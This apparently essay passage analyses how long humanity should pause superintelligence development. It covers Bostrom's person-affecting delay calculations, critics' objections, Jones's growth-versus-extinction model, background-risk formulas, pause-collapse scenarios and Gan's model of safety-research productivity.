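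Some of the waits in Bostrom's paper last for centuries. With a 3% discount rate and a 99% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 825 years. In practice, this means never building the AI, because at a death rate of 2.5% a year, only about nine of today's 8.2 billion people would still be alive at the end (e^(−0.025 × 825) ≈ 1.1 × 10^(−9)).

Better medicine could make waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. So if a pause allowed specialised medical AI, the resulting advances might justify extending it. But even when he assumes that death rates fall to one in 1,400 before superintelligence is launched, the longest optimal wait in his tables is 43 years.

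### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to consider only people alive today. He fears that readers will take the paper as advice to rush, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks it would be reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

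Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, made a related objection on LessWrong, arguing that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it deserves some weight and is worth studying separately. He wrote that concern for children favours a longer wait, while concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. On consent, he said that one can analyse an operation to help a patient decide without claiming the right to decide for them. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't settle who should decide about a pause.

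Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. This slightly overstates the problem, because the 1,400-year calculation requires at least a 3% chance of success. But a generation with a 5% chance would still have had reason to take it, and if many generations had done so, there would probably be nobody left. Habryka also thought that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. They do, but a government can spend less on future people and still care whether there are any.

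Another reader asked people to compare two scenarios. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the second, 97% of people certainly die, and the survivors get very long lives. The two are equal in the now-or-never calculation, yet most people would consider the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it could leave no future generations. Bostrom replied that the calculation measures life expectancy, not whether an option is acceptable, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

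Even a little concern for future generations can justify a longer wait. The same reader considered a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008 years. The extra wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. A 300-year pause would require a much larger sacrifice, about 96% of their life expectancy.

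The reader's suggestion that the wait might never end is less convincing, because research would lower the risk in the meantime. If the best wait is three years today, next year it would be shorter, rather than three years again. Bostrom does describe a real version of the problem, in which the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and each new group may have its own reasons to put off the launch.

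Other readers pointed out that the model doesn't include fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. It also assumes that everyone would get the longer life, not just the rich. Both choices make building superintelligence look better than it should.

### What if AI brought only wealth?

Many people don't want to live for 1,400 years. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones, the economist who modelled shrinking populations, considers how much risk such people should accept for prosperity alone. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

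Running the AI for another year is worthwhile only if the extra consumption is worth more than the risk to everyone's life. If growth is g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ, the AI should keep running while:

value of a year of life, in years of consumption < g/δ

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year, and that a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. The risk outweighs the growth once a year of life is worth more than ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because each extra purchase matters less to them, but economists disagree about how quickly this happens. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, people reach the limit after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich, but humanity has only a 67% chance of surviving that long (e^(−0.4)). If the value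 of extra consumption falls faster, with the square of consumption, they reach the limit after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the chance of survival is 96%. In either case, they should switch the AI off for good once they reach the limit, even though it would still make them richer.

A permanent stop is best here partly because the AI never gets safer. The answer also changes if AI reduces mortality, because people should then accept much more total risk. They would be trading some lives for others, and extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

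*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) mentions that Jones has also studied how much to spend on reducing the risk. American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. At $10 million, removing a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. A pause that removed even a 1% risk of extinction could therefore justify a large economic loss, even without counting future generations.

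Growth may also make people safer in the long run, because richer societies can spend more on safety. Bostrom cites an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that humanity is now advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to protect itself properly. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. This is an argument against a long economic slowdown, but it is weaker if the growth comes from the technology people fear.

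### If future people count

In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many people might one day live around other stars. If each of the roughly 10^13 stars in our supercluster of galaxies supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling those stars would then mean the loss of about 10^14 possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this sounds like a reason to hurry. Those stars will last for billions of years, and his figure for the delay worth accepting, ten million years, is 1% of a billion years.

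Waiting also puts some galaxies out of reach each year, because the universe is expanding. Ord estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion of the volume that people could ever reach. A rough check gives a similar figure, since that volume is a sphere whose radius of about 16.5 billion light-years shrinks by about one light-year per year, a yearly loss of about one part in 5.5 billion (3/16.5 billion). By Ord's estimate, a 300-year pause would lose about one part in 17 million. If this were the only drawback, the pause would be worth it as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.000006 percentage points.

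The impersonal view also makes today's deaths count for very little. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million lives. By that measure, a cut of 14 millionths of a percentage point would outweigh the estimated 1.4 billion lives lost to slower medicine in a 300-year pause. Häggström was extremely uneasy about politicians taking that calculation literally, and he now feels the same about the person-affecting one. His unease seems justified in both cases, since each view gives almost no weight to a loss that most people care about greatly.

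### When are centuries the best wait?

On the impersonal view, the main cost of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* offers the rule of thumb that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. A model on GiveWell's blog estimated how much extra AI risk would cancel out the benefit of being exposed to other dangers for fewer years. It used a survey of conference participants whose median estimate was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, of which AI accounted for five percentage points. On those figures, the other dangers add about 0.16 points a year between 2015 and 2100. Getting superintelligence a year sooner would therefore be worthwhile only if it raised the AI risk by less than that amount, which is about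 3% of the five points.

Neither approach makes the speed of safety research explicit. Bostrom mentions a simple model that does. If b is the yearly background risk, p the initial transition risk and g the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, the chance that humanity survives t years of waiting and then builds superintelligence safely is:

e^(−bt) × (1 − pe^(−gt))

Waiting another year helps as long as research improves the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than background risk takes away. The two balance when the transition risk has fallen to b/(g + b), so the best delay is:

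t = (1/g) × ln[p(g + b)/b]

Again, a negative result means no delay. The following table is an illustration with an initial risk of 50% and assumed values of g.

| Safety progress per year (g) | Background risk per year (b) | Best delay | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 284 years | 2.9% | 89% |
| 1% | 0.09%, Ord's estimate | 180 years | 8.3% | 78% |
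| 20% | 0.1% | 23 years | 0.5% | 97% |
| 2% | 2.5%, close to ordinary mortality | None | 50% | 50% |

The last row connects the two moral views. If m₁ is zero, replacing background risk with ordinary mortality in this formula gives Bostrom's formula for people now alive. An individual's yearly chance of dying is about 28 times Ord's figure for background risk. So people who agree about the danger of AI and the speed of safety research can still disagree about whether to wait two centuries or not at all.

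Centuries are the best wait only under fairly narrow conditions. At Ord's background risk, the longest delay that could be best depends on the initial transition risk:

| Initial transition risk | Longest delay that could be best | Yearly safety progress that makes it best |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 years | 2.3% |
| 25% | 113 years | 0.8% |
| 50% | 258 years | 0.3% |
| 90% | 676 years | 0.06% |

The best delay is shorter if progress is faster or slower than the table gives, so in this model someone who puts the risk at 10% has no reason to wait even half a century. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, as Christiano does for an all-out race, could reasonably favour a delay of more than two centuries, but 300 years would be best only if background risk were below about 0.077% a year.

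Most of the benefit also comes early. In the case where a 284-year pause is best, the chance of success rises from 50% to 79% in the first century and to 89% by the end. The early years would be even more valuable if progress slowed later, as Carlsmith expects.

The model assumes that superintelligence would remove all background risk. If superintelligence removed only half of Ord's 0.09%, people would lose less by waiting, and the best delay in the table's second row would rise from 180 to 245 years. Work on pandemic defences or nuclear arms control during the pause would make a longer wait safer.

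Someone who gives weight to both moral views could score each outcome from 0 to 1 on each view. Building superintelligence at once, with a 50% risk, scores 0.5 on both. Waiting 180 years scores 0.78 on the impersonal view, but only 0.03 for existing people, who get 40 years instead of 1,400. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if existing people's interests have less than about 37% of the total weight. Philosophers don't agree on how to compare scores across moral views, and a shorter delay might be a better compromise than either option.

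### What if the pause collapses?

The calculation so far assumes that people can stop and restart development whenever they choose. The next table adds a 1% yearly chance that the pause collapses and someone builds superintelligence straight away. It covers two of the earlier cases, the 284-year pause with slow safety research and the 23-year pause with fast research.

| What happens | Success, 284-year pause | Success, 23-year pause |
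|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 50% |
| The pause holds for certain | 89% | 97% |
| It may collapse, and the builder uses all the safety research done so far | 73% | 95% |
| It may collapse, and the builder still faces a 50% risk | 51% | 87% |
| It may collapse, and the builder faces a 75% risk | 28% | 82% |

The 284-year pause has only about a 6% chance of lasting its full term, but it could still be well worth trying if whoever ended it could draw on decades of safety research. A secret project might ignore that research, and a sudden jump in computing power could make the launch more dangerous than without a pause. In the worst case in the table, people would be much better off building superintelligence now. The short pause does well in every row because it usually ends as planned.

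Supporters of a long pause need to keep safety research going and share the results even with people they don't trust. Otherwise, much of the benefit would be lost if the pause collapsed. Sharing the results could make a launch safer, but it might also encourage someone to break the pause.

### How productive would safety research have to be?

How long it is best to wait depends heavily on how fast research lowers the risk, which is the subject of Gan's paper. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into stronger AI. A regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays below a ceiling and that each new capability arrives by a deadline, so that a rival can't take the lead.

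The numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would lower that chance to 40%. The regulator allows a year of delay, bringing the total to 30 months, and limits the risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

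Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), it would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

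Gan also gives a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

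Bostrom would rather pause late, when there is a finished system to study, while Gan's plan starts with a pause because early discoveries protect every later model. Which is better depends on whether researchers can learn enough from weak systems and whether what they learn still applies to strong ones. Gan also separates the danger of running a model from the danger of developing a stronger one. Going slowly doesn't by itself reduce the danger of development, and it adds months of danger from running a model, so the extra time helps only if researchers use it well.

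Gan's plan is much better than a pause of centuries, but it relies on safety research being very productive. If research were only 1% as productive as Gan assumes, even the minimum of 17.2 months would become 143 years. At about 0.5%, it would be 300 years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the plan's year of safety work would be one way to start measuring it.
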